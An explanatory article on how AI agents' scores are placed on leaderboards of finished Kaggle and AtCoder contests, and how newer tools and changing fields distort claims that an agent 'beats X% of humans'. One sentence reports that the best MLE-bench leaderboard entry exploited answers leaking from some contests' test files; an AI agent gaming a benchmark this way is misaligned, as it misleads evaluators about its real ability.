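# Comparing AI agents with human leaderboards from older contests: newer tools and changing fields

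## Placing an AI entry on a past contest's leaderboard

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task over many steps, writing code, running it and revising it based on the results. Researchers often test such agents on finished contests, which supply a task, an automatic way to score an answer, and a final ranking of the people who attempted it. They score the agent's answer, find where that score would fall in the ranking, and report the share of people below it. Claims that an agent "beats 80% of humans" at some technical task often come from this method.

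The field of a contest is everyone on its final leaderboard, and an entry's percentile is the share of the field that it beats. A retrospective placement is the rank a new entry would take on the final leaderboard of a finished contest. A live placement is the rank an entry earns while people are still competing.

The two kinds of placement can differ for the same agent, partly because of the time that has passed since the original contest. An agent that attempts a 2017 contest in 2026 can use tools the original entrants didn't have, including newer software libraries, hardware, published techniques, and pretrained models (networks already trained on large general datasets and ready to be adapted to a new task). The agent is also ranked against the people who entered in 2017, who may have been weaker or stronger than those who would enter a similar contest now.

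### How a Kaggle competition ranks its entrants

Kaggle is a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. The organizer of a competition publishes training data with the answers and test data without them, and entrants build a model that predicts the missing answers. In 2019, for example, a group of British universities asked entrants to predict the strength of the magnetic interaction between pairs of atoms in a molecule. They supplied about 4.66 million pairs for training, held back the answers for about 2.5 million more, and offered the top five entrants prizes of $2,000 to $12,500.

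Every competition fixes its scoring function in advance. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *MLE-bench*, reproduce the one for the molecule contest:

score = (1/T) × Σₜ log( (1/nₜ) × Σᵢ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| )

Here T is the number of interaction types, nₜ is the number of atom pairs of type t, yᵢ is the true value for a pair and ŷᵢ is the prediction. The score is the logarithm of the average error within each type, averaged over all types, and lower is better. Because of the logarithm, cutting a type's average error by 1% lowers the score by the same amount however large that error is.

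Kaggle divides the test set into two parts, usually at random, according to Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard*. During the contest, a public leaderboard shows scores on one part. The other part stays hidden until the end and determines the final ranking, called the private leaderboard. Entrants can submit only a limited number of times a day, often five, and only two of their submissions count at the end, according to Packt's *Developing Kaggle Notebooks*. The hidden part matters because an entrant who submits repeatedly can tune a model to the quirks of the public part without making it better at the task.

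Kaggle awards medals by final rank, with thresholds that depend on the number of teams.

| Teams in the contest | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
| 100–249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | top 100 teams | top 50 teams | top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of the field |
| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of the field |

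A bronze medal therefore corresponds to quite different percentiles depending on the size of the field. An entry has to beat about 60% of the other teams to win bronze in a field of 90, but about 90% in a field of 2,000, where only the top 14 win gold.

Ranks and medals also don't show how far apart the scores are. *MLZero* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2025), an Amazon Web Services paper about an agent system of that name, lists the medal thresholds for 21 old competitions. In a tabular-data contest from December 2021, the median entry scored 0.9534 and the bronze, silver and gold thresholds were all 0.9566, so a median entry needed to improve by only 0.0032 to win a medal. In a contest on identifying dog breeds, the median error was 0.4721 and the bronze threshold was 0.0460, so a median entry had to cut its error by about nine-tenths. A newer software library that slightly improves an agent's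 score in every contest could therefore greatly raise its rank in the tabular-data contest but barely change it in the dog-breed contest.

### How an AtCoder Heuristic Contest ranks its entrants

AtCoder is a Japanese company that runs programming contests. In its Heuristic Contests (AHC), entrants write a program for an optimisation problem that nobody can solve optimally in practice, so scores can always go a little higher. AtCoder holds 10 to 18 of these contests a year, each with around 1,000 entrants. Short contests last about four hours and long ones a week or two.

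In one short contest, ahc006, the program receives 1,000 food-delivery orders on a square map, each with a restaurant and a destination. It has two seconds per map to choose exactly 50 orders and plan a route that starts and ends at the central office and visits each chosen restaurant before the matching destination. A route of length T earns 10⁸ / (1000 + T) points, rounded, so shortening a route from 4,000 to 3,600 raises its score from 20,000 to 21,739. AtCoder runs each submission on 100 hidden maps and adds up the points, but a program that fails on any of them scores zero.

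Entrants never see the hidden cases, but AtCoder gives them a generator that produces similar ones, so they can test on their own computers as much as they like. In a short contest, the total score on the hidden cases usually determines the final ranking. After a long contest, AtCoder runs the final programs on a separate, larger hidden set.

AtCoder then converts each entrant's rank into a number, here called AHC performance, which is typically between 0 and 3,500. The official conversion resembles the Elo system in chess. Unlike a plain percentile, it accounts for the ratings of the other contestants, so the same rank earns a higher number against stronger opponents.

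### Inserting an agent into the frozen ranking

MLE-bench is OpenAI's collection of 75 past Kaggle competitions for testing agents. Chan and colleagues started from 5,673 finished competitions, excluded those that ordinary Kaggle users had organised, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. They saved copies of the private leaderboards between May and August 2024. The benchmark scores an agent's file of predictions, then gives it a rank and possibly a medal "as if the agent were participating in the competition at the time". It applies the medal thresholds to all 75 contests, including some in which Kaggle gave no medals.

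Kaggle often keeps the test answers secret even after a contest closes, so Chan and colleagues made new test sets for those contests from the published training data, usually using a tenth of it. They checked that the host's sample submission scored similarly on the old and new sets. The agent's score and the human scores beside it therefore come from different test examples. Agents also work under different conditions. In the standard set-up, an agent has 24 hours, one graphics processor, and a checker that confirms the file is valid without revealing its score. People had weeks or months and got daily feedback from the public leaderboard.

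The main result is the share of attempts that win any medal. The best agent in the original experiments was OpenAI's o1-preview model running inside AIDE, a program that repeatedly prompted it to improve its solution. It won a medal in 16.9% of attempts and beat the median human in 29.4%. On the leaderboard OpenAI keeps with the benchmark's code, the best entry from February 2026 scored 77.8%, though its developers acknowledged that it exploited answers leaking from the test files of some contests. The best entries without known leakage scored 61.3%.

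*ALE-Bench* does the same for 40 AtCoder problems from contests held between March 2021 and April 2025. Imajuku, Horie and colleagues (2025) built it at the Japanese company Sakana AI in collaboration with AtCoder, which gave them access to material that Kaggle does not release. The full version runs the agent's program on the test cases that decided the original contest, finds where its total falls on the old leaderboard, and assigns the agent the AHC performance that went with that rank. In a few contests, an entrant's points on each case depend on how everyone else did on it, so the benchmark recalculates all the human totals with the agent included before ranking the entrants.

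The test cases in ALE-Bench are therefore less of a compromise than those in MLE-bench, but the agent has no live leaderboard. During the original contests, people could watch one another's scores rise and sometimes guess from them which approach was working. Imajuku and colleagues count the lack of a live leaderboard as a slight handicap for the agent.

Besides differences in tools and fields, these comparisons often involve rebuilt test data, solutions the model may have seen in training, and unequal working time.

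### Three meanings of "beats X% of humans"

A reader told that an agent beat 80% of the entrants in a 2019 contest may take that figure as an answer to any of the following questions.

| Question | Agent's toolset | Humans in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Where would this entry have ranked then? | today's | the original field, with the tools of its time |
| Where would the agent have ranked with the tools of the time? | that of the contest's date | the original field, with the tools of its time |
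| Where would the agent rank among today's entrants? | today's | today's field, with today's tools |

A retrospective placement shows only where an entry would have ranked at the time of the contest. The agent's newer tools don't make that placement less valid, because the rank depends only on the submitted predictions or program. The agent's predictions would have earned the same rank if someone could have uploaded them in 2019, regardless of how the agent produced them.

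The same number is misleading as a comparison of skill. Suppose that in the molecule contest the agent downloads a chemistry model that researchers released in 2023 and adapts it in an afternoon. Some of its lead over the 2019 field is then due to those researchers' work. We can try to remove that advantage by asking where the agent would have ranked with the tools of the time, which will usually give a lower percentile. But the question is somewhat artificial, because an experimenter can remove a library from the agent's computer but can't remove what the language model learned about later techniques in training.

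For deciding whether to give work to an agent or a data scientist, the agent's rank among today's entrants, who also have modern tools, is more useful than its rank with period tools. The two ranks would be the same if newer tools helped agents and people equally and the field's skill had not changed, but neither condition is safe to assume. A tool that automates most of the work may help a weak entrant far more than a strong one, and a contest series can gain or lose experienced regulars.

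Published percentiles sometimes mix fields from different years. Imajuku and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini-high model four hours on each problem, during which it could test and revise its program. Its average AHC performance was 1,520, which put it in the top 22.3% of AtCoder users. Its rating, computed with AtCoder's formula for people, put it in the top 11.8%. The rating is more favorable because the formula rewards an entrant's best contests and lowers the rating very little for bad ones. Imajuku and colleagues think it overstates the ability of an agent with uneven results, and they recommend using the average. Both percentiles compare the agent with AtCoder users as of May 2025, but its scores come from ranks against fields going back to 2021. The percentiles therefore look like ranks among current entrants, although the agent never competed with those entrants under equal conditions.

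### What the authors concede about older contests

The three benchmark papers acknowledge that a contest's date matters, but none estimates how many places it changes an AI entry's rank.

Chan and colleagues report that o1-preview averaged seven gold medals across the 75 contests, while Kaggle requires five for the title of Grandmaster. They immediately add that in many cases the agents had more recent technology than the human participants. They also list as a limitation that algorithmic progress may have made older contests easier for an agent with today's knowledge and tools. To account for this, they label each contest's complexity by how long an experienced engineer would need today to produce a sensible solution: under two hours for "low", two to ten for "medium", and more than ten for "high".

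The complexity labels show where the medals come from. o1-preview won a medal in 34.3% of attempts at low-complexity contests, compared with 8.8% for medium and 10.0% for high. But the labels don't change the old rankings, and a medal in a contest that modern software has made easy still counts as one medal in the total. A contest may also be labeled low-complexity because it was always simple. In that case the original entrants found it simple too, and the agent gained little from competing later.

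Imajuku and colleagues make a similar concession about a shorter span of years. Their earliest contest dates only from March 2021, but they note that algorithms and implementations developed since then can make high scores easier to reach. ALE-Bench also runs every program in AtCoder's 2023 software environment, although some contests originally used an older one on slightly slower machines. When the researchers reran some solutions on the newer system, scores and rankings hardly changed. This is decent evidence that the newer machines and compilers make little difference. It doesn't address the larger concern that an agent can use newer algorithms and implementations, because the rerun solutions still use the old ones.

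Fang and colleagues had an incentive to take the old leaderboards at face value, because their system won six gold medals on 21 MLE-bench contests. They nevertheless write that these leaderboards often reflect limited hardware and algorithms, and that rankings from contests closed years ago may not reflect what people can do now.

The little evidence available suggests that hardware has a small effect, at least for early agents. Chan and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-4o with zero, one and two graphics processors, and it won medals in 9.1%, 8.7% and 10.2% of attempts, respectively, differences well within the noise. But in the logs they inspected, the agent never tried to use the second processor, so the result may reflect GPT-4o's behavior more than the value of hardware. Fang and colleagues ran their system on eight much larger processors. Because of the doubts about human rankings,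 they put more weight on how agents rank against one another. This largely avoids the problem of dates but doesn't show how the agents compare with people.

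## How tools and field strength change a percentile

Newer tools and a stronger or weaker field can each change an agent's percentile. The size of the change depends on the agent's rank and on how closely the human scores are clustered. A small model shows how the two effects combine.

### One agent, three percentiles

Suppose that scores in an old contest follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and that higher scores are better. If zero is the old field's average and one unit is its standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, then about two-thirds of the field scores between −1 and 1.

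Three numbers, all in this unit, determine where the agent lands:

- a is the agent's standing in today's field when everyone has equal tools, meaning how far its score lies above or below today's average.
- t is the tool gain, the improvement in score that the newer toolset gives an entrant of unchanged skill.
- g is the field gain, the rise in the field's average skill between the old contest and today, with the toolset held equal.

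An agent that matches today's average entrant has a = 0. With the older contest's tools, it would score g on the old scale, because today's average entrant is better than the old one by g. Today's tools add t. In general, an agent using today's tools scores a + t + g on the old scale.

Turning a score into a percentile requires the normal cumulative distribution function, written Φ. Φ(z) is the share of a normally distributed group that scores less than z standard deviations above the average. Half the group scores below the average, so Φ(0) is 50%, while Φ(1) is 84.1% and Φ(−1) is 15.9%.

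The table applies the formulas to an invented agent with a = 0, t = 1 and g = 0.5.

| Comparison | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Old field, agent with today's tools (the reported percentile) | Φ(a + t + g) | Φ(1.5) = 93.3% |
| Old field, agent with the tools of the time | Φ(a + g) | Φ(0.5) = 69.1% |
| Today's field, everyone with today's tools | Φ(a) | Φ(0) = 50.0% |

The tool gain doesn't affect the last row because, in the model, new tools raise everyone's score equally. The field gain doesn't affect it because the agent now faces today's entrants. So an agent that is exactly average by today's standards can still beat 93% of the humans on an old leaderboard.

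A tool gain of 1 is large. It means the newer tools alone would have lifted a median entrant in the old contest above 84% of the field.

### Why percentile points can't simply be subtracted

In the invented case, the tool gain alone would raise the agent from 50% to 84.1%, an increase of 34.1 points. The field gain alone would raise it from 50% to 69.1%, an increase of 19.1 points. These increases add up to about 53 points, but the combined increase is only 43.3 points. An analyst who subtracted both separate increases from the reported 93.3% would get about 40% and wrongly rate an average agent as below average.

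The number of percentile points the newer tools contributed depends on whether they are removed before or after correcting for the field, and both answers are right. Removing the tools first lowers the percentile from 93.3% to 69.1%, a loss of 24.2 points. Correcting for the field first lowers it to 84.1%, and removing the tools then lowers it by another 34.1 points.

In a normal distribution, most entrants are near the middle, so the same improvement moves an entrant past more people there than near the top. In a field of 1,000, an improvement of 0.1 standard deviations moves a median entrant past about 40 others, but someone at the 99th percentile past only two or three.

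The correction therefore has to happen on the score scale. The analyst converts the reported percentile to a score by running Φ backwards, subtracts t and g, and converts the result back to a percentile. With the same t = 1 and g = 0.5, this gives:

| Reported percentile | With the tools of the time | In today's field |
|---|---|---|
| 50.0% | 15.9% | 6.7% |
| 80.0% | 43.7% | 25.5% |
| 93.3% | 69.1% | 50.0% |
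| 99.0% | 90.8% | 79.6% |

The full correction lowers a reported 80% by about 54 points but a reported 99% by only 19. An agent near the top loses fewer points because few people have scores close to its own. Claims of beating three-quarters or four-fifths of humans are therefore the most sensitive to a contest's age, at least for gains of this size.

The correction has to come before averaging percentiles over several contests. An agent that scores 80% in each of two contests has the same average as one that scores 99% and 61%, but after the correction above, the first averages 25.5% and the second about 45%. Readers can't make this correction if a paper publishes only the average percentile.

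### Crowded leaderboards

Real scores can be packed far more tightly than a bell curve suggests. In the December 2021 tabular-data contest described earlier, the median score and the bronze-medal cutoff differed by only 0.0032. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,189 teams in that contest, so about 475 of them finished within that range.

Ko and colleagues used percentile to score agents on 17 MLE-bench contests while testing a system that predicts how an agent's program will run before the agent runs it. They give an example of a weakness in this measure, which is that a small difference in accuracy can change the percentile a lot. In a contest on converting written English, such as dates and numbers, into the words a person would speak, an accuracy of 0.964 ranks at the 6th percentile and 0.990 at the 47th. The contest had 261 teams, so a difference of 0.026 in accuracy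 changed the rank by more than 100 places.

The difference between scores of 0.964 and 0.990 is larger than it looks, because going from one to the other cuts mistakes per thousand from 36 to 10. That may take an entrant considerable work, but an agent with a newer tool that does this work automatically gains all the leaderboard places between those scores at once.

Tschalzev, Marton and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Perspective on Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Tabular Data*, also warn that a large gain in rank may reflect a minor gain in score. They see this especially in contests where people shared their solutions widely and many teams submitted similar entries. *AgentGA* (2026), which evaluates an agent on old Kaggle leaderboards, points out that where scores are sparse, an agent can instead improve its score greatly and pass almost nobody.

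When scores are close together, ranks can also change easily for reasons unrelated to tools. *The Ladder* (2015) examined a Kaggle contest on predicting the quality of photographs, in which 8,400 test examples determined the final ranking. When the researchers split those examples randomly into two halves and scored the top 50 submissions on each, the chance variation was large compared with the differences between the submissions. Changes to the scoring can affect ranks even more. *Global Wheat Challenge 2020* (2021) corrected the labels and simplified the metric in a contest on detecting wheat heads in photographs, and found that the ninth-placed solution would have come second and the third-placed one would have fallen below rank 100.

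Both findings are relevant to MLE-bench, which often scores agents on rebuilt test sets with its own grading code. Its agents' scores may be comparable with human scores on average, but an agent's rank in a crowded contest could still be badly wrong. These errors can go in either direction, so averaging over many contests reduces them. Averaging doesn't remove the gain from newer tools, because that gain mostly shifts ranks in one direction.

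### Ceilings and coarse scores

In some contests, many teams reach the perfect score. One contest, on spotting cactuses in aerial photographs, scored teams by AUC, which measures how reliably a model ranks true cases above false ones; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ko and colleagues counted 150 teams out of 1,221 that scored exactly 1. An agent that also scores 1 ties with those 150 teams and beats only 87.7% of the field, and better tools cannot raise that percentage.

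If an agent would have scored the maximum of 1 even with the tools of the time, newer tools don't change its percentile. But if it reaches 1 only because of newer tools, it ties with the winners, and nothing on the leaderboard distinguishes it from people who got the same score with older methods.

The best score achievable in practice can also be far from a perfect one. A Kaggle contest on predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer used log loss, a metric that penalizes confident wrong predictions and is zero for perfect ones. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) calculates that an entry that always predicted the overall frequencies of the outcomes would score 1.096. The gold threshold was 0.984, so the best of 1,688 teams had covered only about a tenth of the distance to a perfect score, probably because much of people's preference can't be predicted from the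 text. In such a contest, even an excellent new tool may improve the score only slightly, but a slight improvement may move an entry up many places.

Teams also crowd together when scores move in large steps. The planning track of a 2025 contest for AI agents in industrial maintenance had 11 public test scenarios, each pass-or-fail and worth about 9.09 points. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026) reports that four teams tied for first at 72.73 and several others tied one scenario lower, at 63.64. A slightly better tool would not change a team's rank until it let the team solve one more scenario, which would move the team past everyone it had been tied with.

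### Medal cut-offs

Medals turn a gradual improvement into an all-or-nothing result. The cactus contest is an extreme case. A perfect score and a score of 0.99996 both rank at the 87.7th percentile, but the perfect score wins gold and the slightly lower one wins no medal.

To see how a cut-off affects an agent's overall medal rate in the model, suppose that the invented agent is average in today's field overall, but its standing varies between contests with a standard deviation of 1. The bronze threshold in large fields is about the 90th percentile, which corresponds to a score of 1.28. Against today's entrants, the agent would win a medal in 10% of contests. Against the old field, it would win one in about 22% of contests using the tools of the time and about 59% using today's tools. The same agent's medal rate could therefore be almost six times as high in old contests as in current ones.

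The effect would be much smaller for an agent that was always far above or far below the cut-off. School tests have the same problem, since the share of students above a passing mark depends heavily on where the mark is. The American Institutes for Research (2021) cautions that this can mislead people about trends and gaps, especially when scores aren't normally distributed.

Counting gold medals can rank two agents in the opposite order from their mean percentiles. Ko and colleagues gave six versions of an agent three attempts at each of 17 contests. The basic version won gold in 11.8% of its attempts, twice the rate of one improved version, but its mean percentile was 36.9, compared with 47.2 for the improved version. More than half of the golds came from one contest with only 50 teams, and 12 of the 17 contests produced no golds. Newer tools could have raised scores considerably in those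 12 contests without adding a gold.

*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* uses an alternative that avoids both ranks and cut-offs. Its gold-normalized score is

100 × (s − s₀) / (s_gold − s₀)

where s is the agent's score, s₀ is the score of an entry that does nothing useful, and s_gold is the gold threshold. An agent gets 0 for a useless entry, 100 for matching the threshold, and more than 100 for exceeding it.

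A gold-normalized score doesn't jump when an agent passes a crowd of similar entries, but it can make real differences look trivial. In a tabular-data contest from May 2022, the gold threshold was an AUC of 0.99823. An agent using LightGBM, a library that combines many decision trees, got stuck at 0.98696, then reached 0.99489 after switching to a neural network. The switch cut its distance from a perfect AUC by about 60%, but its gold-normalized score rose only from 97.7 to 99.3. The score also still depends on the contest's date, because the competitors whose scores set the gold threshold were using the tools of 2022.

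### Where the assumptions fail

The easiest assumption to test is that scores are normally distributed, and it fails for the raw scores in the English text contest. A normal curve through the two points that Ko and colleagues report would put about 30% of the teams above 100% accuracy, so the real scores must bunch up below the maximum.

The model can still be used when the raw scores aren't normally distributed. A rank depends only on the order of the scores, so an analyst can stretch the scale until the scores look normal, for example by using the logarithm of the error rate instead of the accuracy. Large groups of exact ties are an exception, because no stretching separates them. But the model also requires that a new tool add the same amount at every point on the stretched scale. That is a much stronger assumption, and the shape of a leaderboard can't confirm it.

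A long tail of weak entries also complicates the adjustment. *AgentGA* and Tschalzev and colleagues both note that Kaggle fields include casual entrants as well as serious ones. Suppose that 30% of a field submitted something nearly worthless and that the scores of the other 70% were normally distributed. An agent that was average among the serious entrants would beat 65% of the whole field. Gains totaling 1.5 of the serious group's standard deviations would raise it to 95.3%. An analyst who assumed that the whole field was normally distributed and subtracted 1.5 standard deviations would get 57% instead of 65%. It is safer to subtract the gain in the contest's scoring units and look up the resulting score on the actual leaderboard.

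There is more direct evidence against the assumption that newer tools help everyone equally. Tschalzev and colleagues entered modern models in ten finished Kaggle contests as late submissions, which Kaggle scores without changing the ranking. In a 2016 contest on insurance claims, many of the useful columns held categories instead of quantities. XGBoost, a library already in use at the time, beat 40% of the field with its default treatment of those columns. When the researchers encoded the categories by hand, XGBoost beat 99%. CatBoost, a newer library that does much of this encoding itself, beat essentially everyone with or without the hand encoding.

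Switching to CatBoost would have gained about 60 points for an entrant who didn't encode the categories, and about one point for an entrant who knew how to encode them. Points count for more near the top, but the difference is still large after allowing for that. Here CatBoost mostly replaced a skill that strong entrants already had.

In a 2017 insurance contest, the same switch made almost no difference. By default, XGBoost beat 69% of the field and CatBoost beat 71%, and both needed a different encoding to reach the top few percent. A single value of t for all contests is therefore unrealistic. Results from fully automated software vary at least as much. One such program beat 99.6% of the field in one of the ten contests and 20.5% in another.

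If agents and people gain different amounts from newer tools, the gains no longer cancel in today's field. Let a be the agent's standing when everyone has the tools of the time, t₁ the agent's gain from newer tools, and t₂ the average gain for today's entrants. The agent's percentile in today's field is then Φ(a + t₁ − t₂). If a = 0, t₁ = 1 and t₂ = 0.6, the percentile is Φ(0.4), or 65.5%. If the two gains are swapped, it is 34.5%. An agent that uses new libraries clumsily could therefore rank well on an old leaderboard even as its standing relative to people falls.

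Tools that mostly help weak entrants also narrow the spread of today's scores. If the spread is half what it was, an agent 0.5 old standard deviations above today's average beats 84.1% of today's field, compared with 69.1% under the basic model. An agent the same distance below the average beats 15.9%, compared with 30.9%.

### When the bias is small or negative

The reported percentile overstates the agent's rank among today's entrants only if t + g is positive. A field can weaken, for example when experienced regulars leave, which makes g negative. With t = 0.5 and g = −0.5, an average agent gets a reported percentile of 50%, which is its correct rank today. With period tools, the same agent would be at 30.9%, so the reported percentile is still too high for that comparison. If the field has weakened by more than the tools have improved, the old leaderboard understates the agent's rank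 today.

The tool gain can be close to zero when the best method for a task was already available at the time of the contest, or when an agent doesn't use the newer tools. It can also be negative. In the contest where automated software beat only 20.5% of the field, the best single model in Tschalzev and colleagues' tests beat 66.2% with the same standard data preparation. An agent that relied on the automated software would have done worse than one that used that model.

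A weaker or stronger human field also doesn't change the score of an attempt that produces no valid answer. The basic agent in Ko and colleagues' experiments failed to submit valid predictions in 21.6% of its attempts, and each of these counted as zero. The bias in the agent's average therefore comes only from the remaining attempts.

Agents in these benchmarks also work under handicaps unrelated to the contest's date, such as having less time than the original entrants. When Chan and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 hours per contest instead of the usual 24, the share of attempts that won a medal rose from 8.7% to 11.8%. The rebuilt test sets also left agents with less training data than the original entrants.

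Some people gained a further advantage from the unlabeled test data. In six of the ten contests that Tschalzev and colleagues studied, the winning-level solutions they reconstructed used this data to adapt to differences between the training and test examples. In three of those contests, none of their models reached the top 1% without doing so. An agent with access to the test data could use the same technique, but one that doesn't think of it is at a disadvantage.

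A handicap of size h changes the reported percentile to Φ(a + t + g − h). In the original example, a handicap of 0.5 would lower it from 93.3% to 84.1%. Without a handicap, the percentile would also be 84.1% if the tools and field together had contributed 1 instead of 1.5. The leaderboard alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so estimating t requires an experiment that changes only the tools.

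## What contestants could use in each period

An agent gains more from newer tools if the original entrants had worse ones, but the year of a contest is only a rough guide to which tools they had. A method can exist for years before someone writes software that makes it practical, and most entrants may not use good software until well after its release. In 2013, nobody on Kaggle could have used the boosting libraries that later dominated. Those libraries were available by 2016, so part of an agent's lead over a 2016 entrant who ignored them reflects knowledge that other entrants already had.

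### Gradient boosting

Many Kaggle contests supply their data as a table, with a row for each case and a column for each known fact. For much of the past decade, the leading method for such data has been gradient boosting, which adds up many decision trees. A decision tree sorts cases into groups with a series of yes-or-no questions and makes one prediction for each group. Boosting fits the trees one after another, each to the errors that remain:

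Fₘ(x) = Fₘ₋₁(x) + ν × hₘ(x)

Here Fₘ₋₁(x) is the prediction for case x before the new tree is added, hₘ(x) is the new tree's output, and ν is the learning rate, a fraction that limits each tree's influence. If the true value is 10 and the current prediction is 6, the new tree is trained to predict the difference, 4. If it outputs exactly 4 and ν = 0.2, the new prediction is 6 + 0.2 × 4 = 6.8.

Jerome Friedman published gradient boosting in 2001, and by 2013 free packages offered it in Python and R. The faster libraries came later. *Learnings from Kaggle's Forecasting Competitions* (Bojer and Meldgaard, 2020) reviews the leading entries in six contests and notes when new libraries first appeared among them. Tschalzev and colleagues recorded the best single model in one strong solution to each of their ten contests. The table combines these findings with the libraries' release dates.

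| Library | First release | Paper | Early sighting near the top of a contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 2014 | 2016 | third place in a 2015 sales contest |
| LightGBM | 2016 | 2017 | part of the winning entry in a 2018 grocery contest |
| CatBoost | 2017 | 2017 | best single model in a solution to a 2019 fraud contest |

Entrants in 2015 already had XGBoost, although its paper came out later. It was the best single model in the solutions that Tschalzev and colleagues chose for one contest in each of 2015, 2016 and 2017. LightGBM's main attraction was speed. As Bojer and Meldgaard point out, a faster library lets an entrant try more ways of preparing the data, so it can improve results even if it predicts no better from the same columns.

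### What entrants used in the 2013 Amazon contest

In Kaggle's 2013 Amazon Employee Access Challenge, entrants predicted whether an employee would get access to a company resource. They had 32,769 past requests for training and 58,921 for testing, and Kaggle scored their predictions by AUC. The data had only nine columns, all containing codes for things such as the resource, the manager and the job title. One column was redundant, and the most varied had 7,518 different codes. The codes had no numerical meaning, so the main task was turning them into something a model could use.

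The winners, Paul Duan and Benjamin Solecki, published their code, which used version 0.13 of scikit-learn, a general machine-learning package for Python. Their final blend gave Duan's predictions two-thirds of the weight. Duan's part combined 14 models: five logistic regressions, five random forests and four gradient-boosting models. A logistic regression adds up a weight for each fact about a case and converts the total to a probability. A random forest averages the predictions of many independently built decision trees.

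Solecki also used all three methods. Comments in his code list scores, apparently AUCs, of 0.8749 for gradient boosting and 0.8803 and 0.8903 for two kinds of forest. So boosting was available to the winners, but it was one of several methods they used and possibly not the best.

Solecki's logistic regression used pairs and triples of columns, such as a particular manager together with a particular department, and he turned each combination into a yes-or-no column. His program then repeatedly added whichever group of these columns most improved the AUC in ten validation runs, and stopped when no addition helped. He also posted this code separately as bensolucky, in a repository called *Amazon*, where he describes merging the rarest combinations into a few shared columns as his most critical change. He started from code that another entrant, Miroslaw Horbal, had posted on the contest forum,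 and Horbal had built on an earlier script by Duan. Contestants could therefore already use published techniques while the contest was running.

Other entrants used similar methods. NYC Data Science's *Kaggle Talk Series* describes a solution in R that stacked gradient boosting, random forests, regularized linear models and support vector machines, training another model to combine their predictions. FastML's *Amazon aspires to automate access control*, a blog post written during the contest, used plain logistic regression in a fast program called Vowpal Wabbit. At the time, an AUC of 0.875 was enough for the top fifth of the leaderboard.

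An agent entering this contest now would probably start with CatBoost, which replaces each code with the average outcome for that code. It calculates the average only from rows that come earlier in a random order, so a row's own answer doesn't leak into the model's input. CatBoost can also combine columns automatically, which replaces some of the work Solecki did with pairs and triples.

*CatBoost* (2017) reports a log loss of 0.139 for CatBoost on the Amazon data. The losses for XGBoost and LightGBM were each 17% higher, even though all three used CatBoost's method of converting codes. Other ways of averaging outcomes raised CatBoost's own loss by between 4.5% and 40%, so the conversion method alone can matter a great deal. These figures don't translate into a leaderboard rank, because the contest used AUC. They may also overstate CatBoost's performance a little, since its developers chose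 the datasets.

The agent would have the winners' method as well as the newer library. Tschalzev and colleagues' version of an expert solution expands the nine original columns to 315. A language model may have learned how to build such columns from public code.

### From statistical models to boosted trees and neural networks

Bojer and Meldgaard studied six contests, held between 2014 and 2018, in which entrants forecast store sales, restaurant visits or Wikipedia traffic. They read the forum posts of the top 25 entrants in each contest and classified the methods. Many entrants never described their solutions, so the table counts only those who did.

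| Contest | Described solutions in the top 25 | Used boosted trees or neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Walmart store sales, 2014 | 12 | 2 |
| Walmart sales in stormy weather, 2015 | 6 | 2 |
| Rossmann store sales, 2015 | 6 | 6 |
| Wikipedia traffic, 2017 | 12 | 10 |
| Corporación Favorita groceries, 2018 | 13 | 13 |
| Recruit restaurant visits, 2018 | 11 | 11 |

The change was abrupt. In the first two contests, 4 of 18 described solutions used boosted trees and none used neural networks. In the last four, 40 of 42 used one or both. Bojer and Meldgaard attribute this to the newer methods being immature or unavailable at first. XGBoost came too late for the 2014 Walmart contest, and entrants who tried it in the stormy-weather contest hadn't yet worked out how to adapt it to forecasting.

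Bojer and Meldgaard think the data mattered too. The four later contests had many days with no sales or visits, along with useful information about events such as promotions and holidays, and boosted trees and neural networks handle such data well. In the 2014 Walmart contest, entrants did well mostly by modeling seasons and holidays accurately. The third-place entry took a weighted average of the two closest weeks from the previous year, adjusted it for growth and warm days, and came within 4% of the winner. Bojer and Meldgaard say it is impossible to know whether statistical methods would still win the first two contests today. LightGBM therefore doesn't necessarily give an agent a large advantage over the 2014 field, which didn't have it.

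Some of the later progress came from technique and required no new software. The Rossmann winner succeeded largely by giving XGBoost better columns, such as moving averages of sales and the number of days until a holiday. Entrants in the 2018 grocery contest reused this approach, and the winner also borrowed a network design that had finished sixth in the Wikipedia contest. In principle, an entrant in early 2015 could have built the same columns for XGBoost, but without the written descriptions available to entrants in 2018.

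Older methods remained useful. In the 2018 restaurant contest, an entrant using a Kalman filter, a statistical method from around 1960, finished 33rd with an error only 2.4% above the winner's.

### Pretrained networks for images and text

A neural network trained from scratch to recognize images usually needs more labeled examples than most contests supply. A contestant can instead download a pretrained network, replace its final layer and continue training it on the contest's images. Much of what the network has already learned about edges, textures and shapes carries over.

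The usual collection for pretraining was ImageNet, whose organizers ran an annual contest on sorting images into 1,000 categories. Escalante and Kruchinina (2023), in *Academic Competitions*, describe how the network AlexNet drastically cut the error rate in the third round, in 2012. VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet followed by 2015, and the contests helped establish pretraining as standard practice. A contestant with a few thousand images gained little from these network designs until researchers also shared the trained weights, the numbers that store what a network has learned.

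Similar tools for text came later. In 2018, Google published BERT, a language model that people could adapt to tasks such as classifying comments. The company Hugging Face then made BERT and similar models easy to load through its transformers library. Before BERT, contestants could download word vectors, which represent each word as a list of numbers, but a word had the same vector in every sentence.

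In *Kaggle Chronicles*, Bönisch and Losaria (2025) tracked when Kaggle users adopted such tools by extracting the names of imported packages from about 5.4 million versions of public notebooks, the documents in which users write and share code. Among notebooks for contests, XGBoost dominated from 2015 to 2017 and was then overtaken by LightGBM. Use of the deep-learning libraries TensorFlow and PyTorch rose from around 2018, as did use of transformers, which grew especially fast from 2020. Between 2022 and 2025, more notebooks imported AutoGluon, which trains and combines models automatically, and OpenAI's package for calling its language models.

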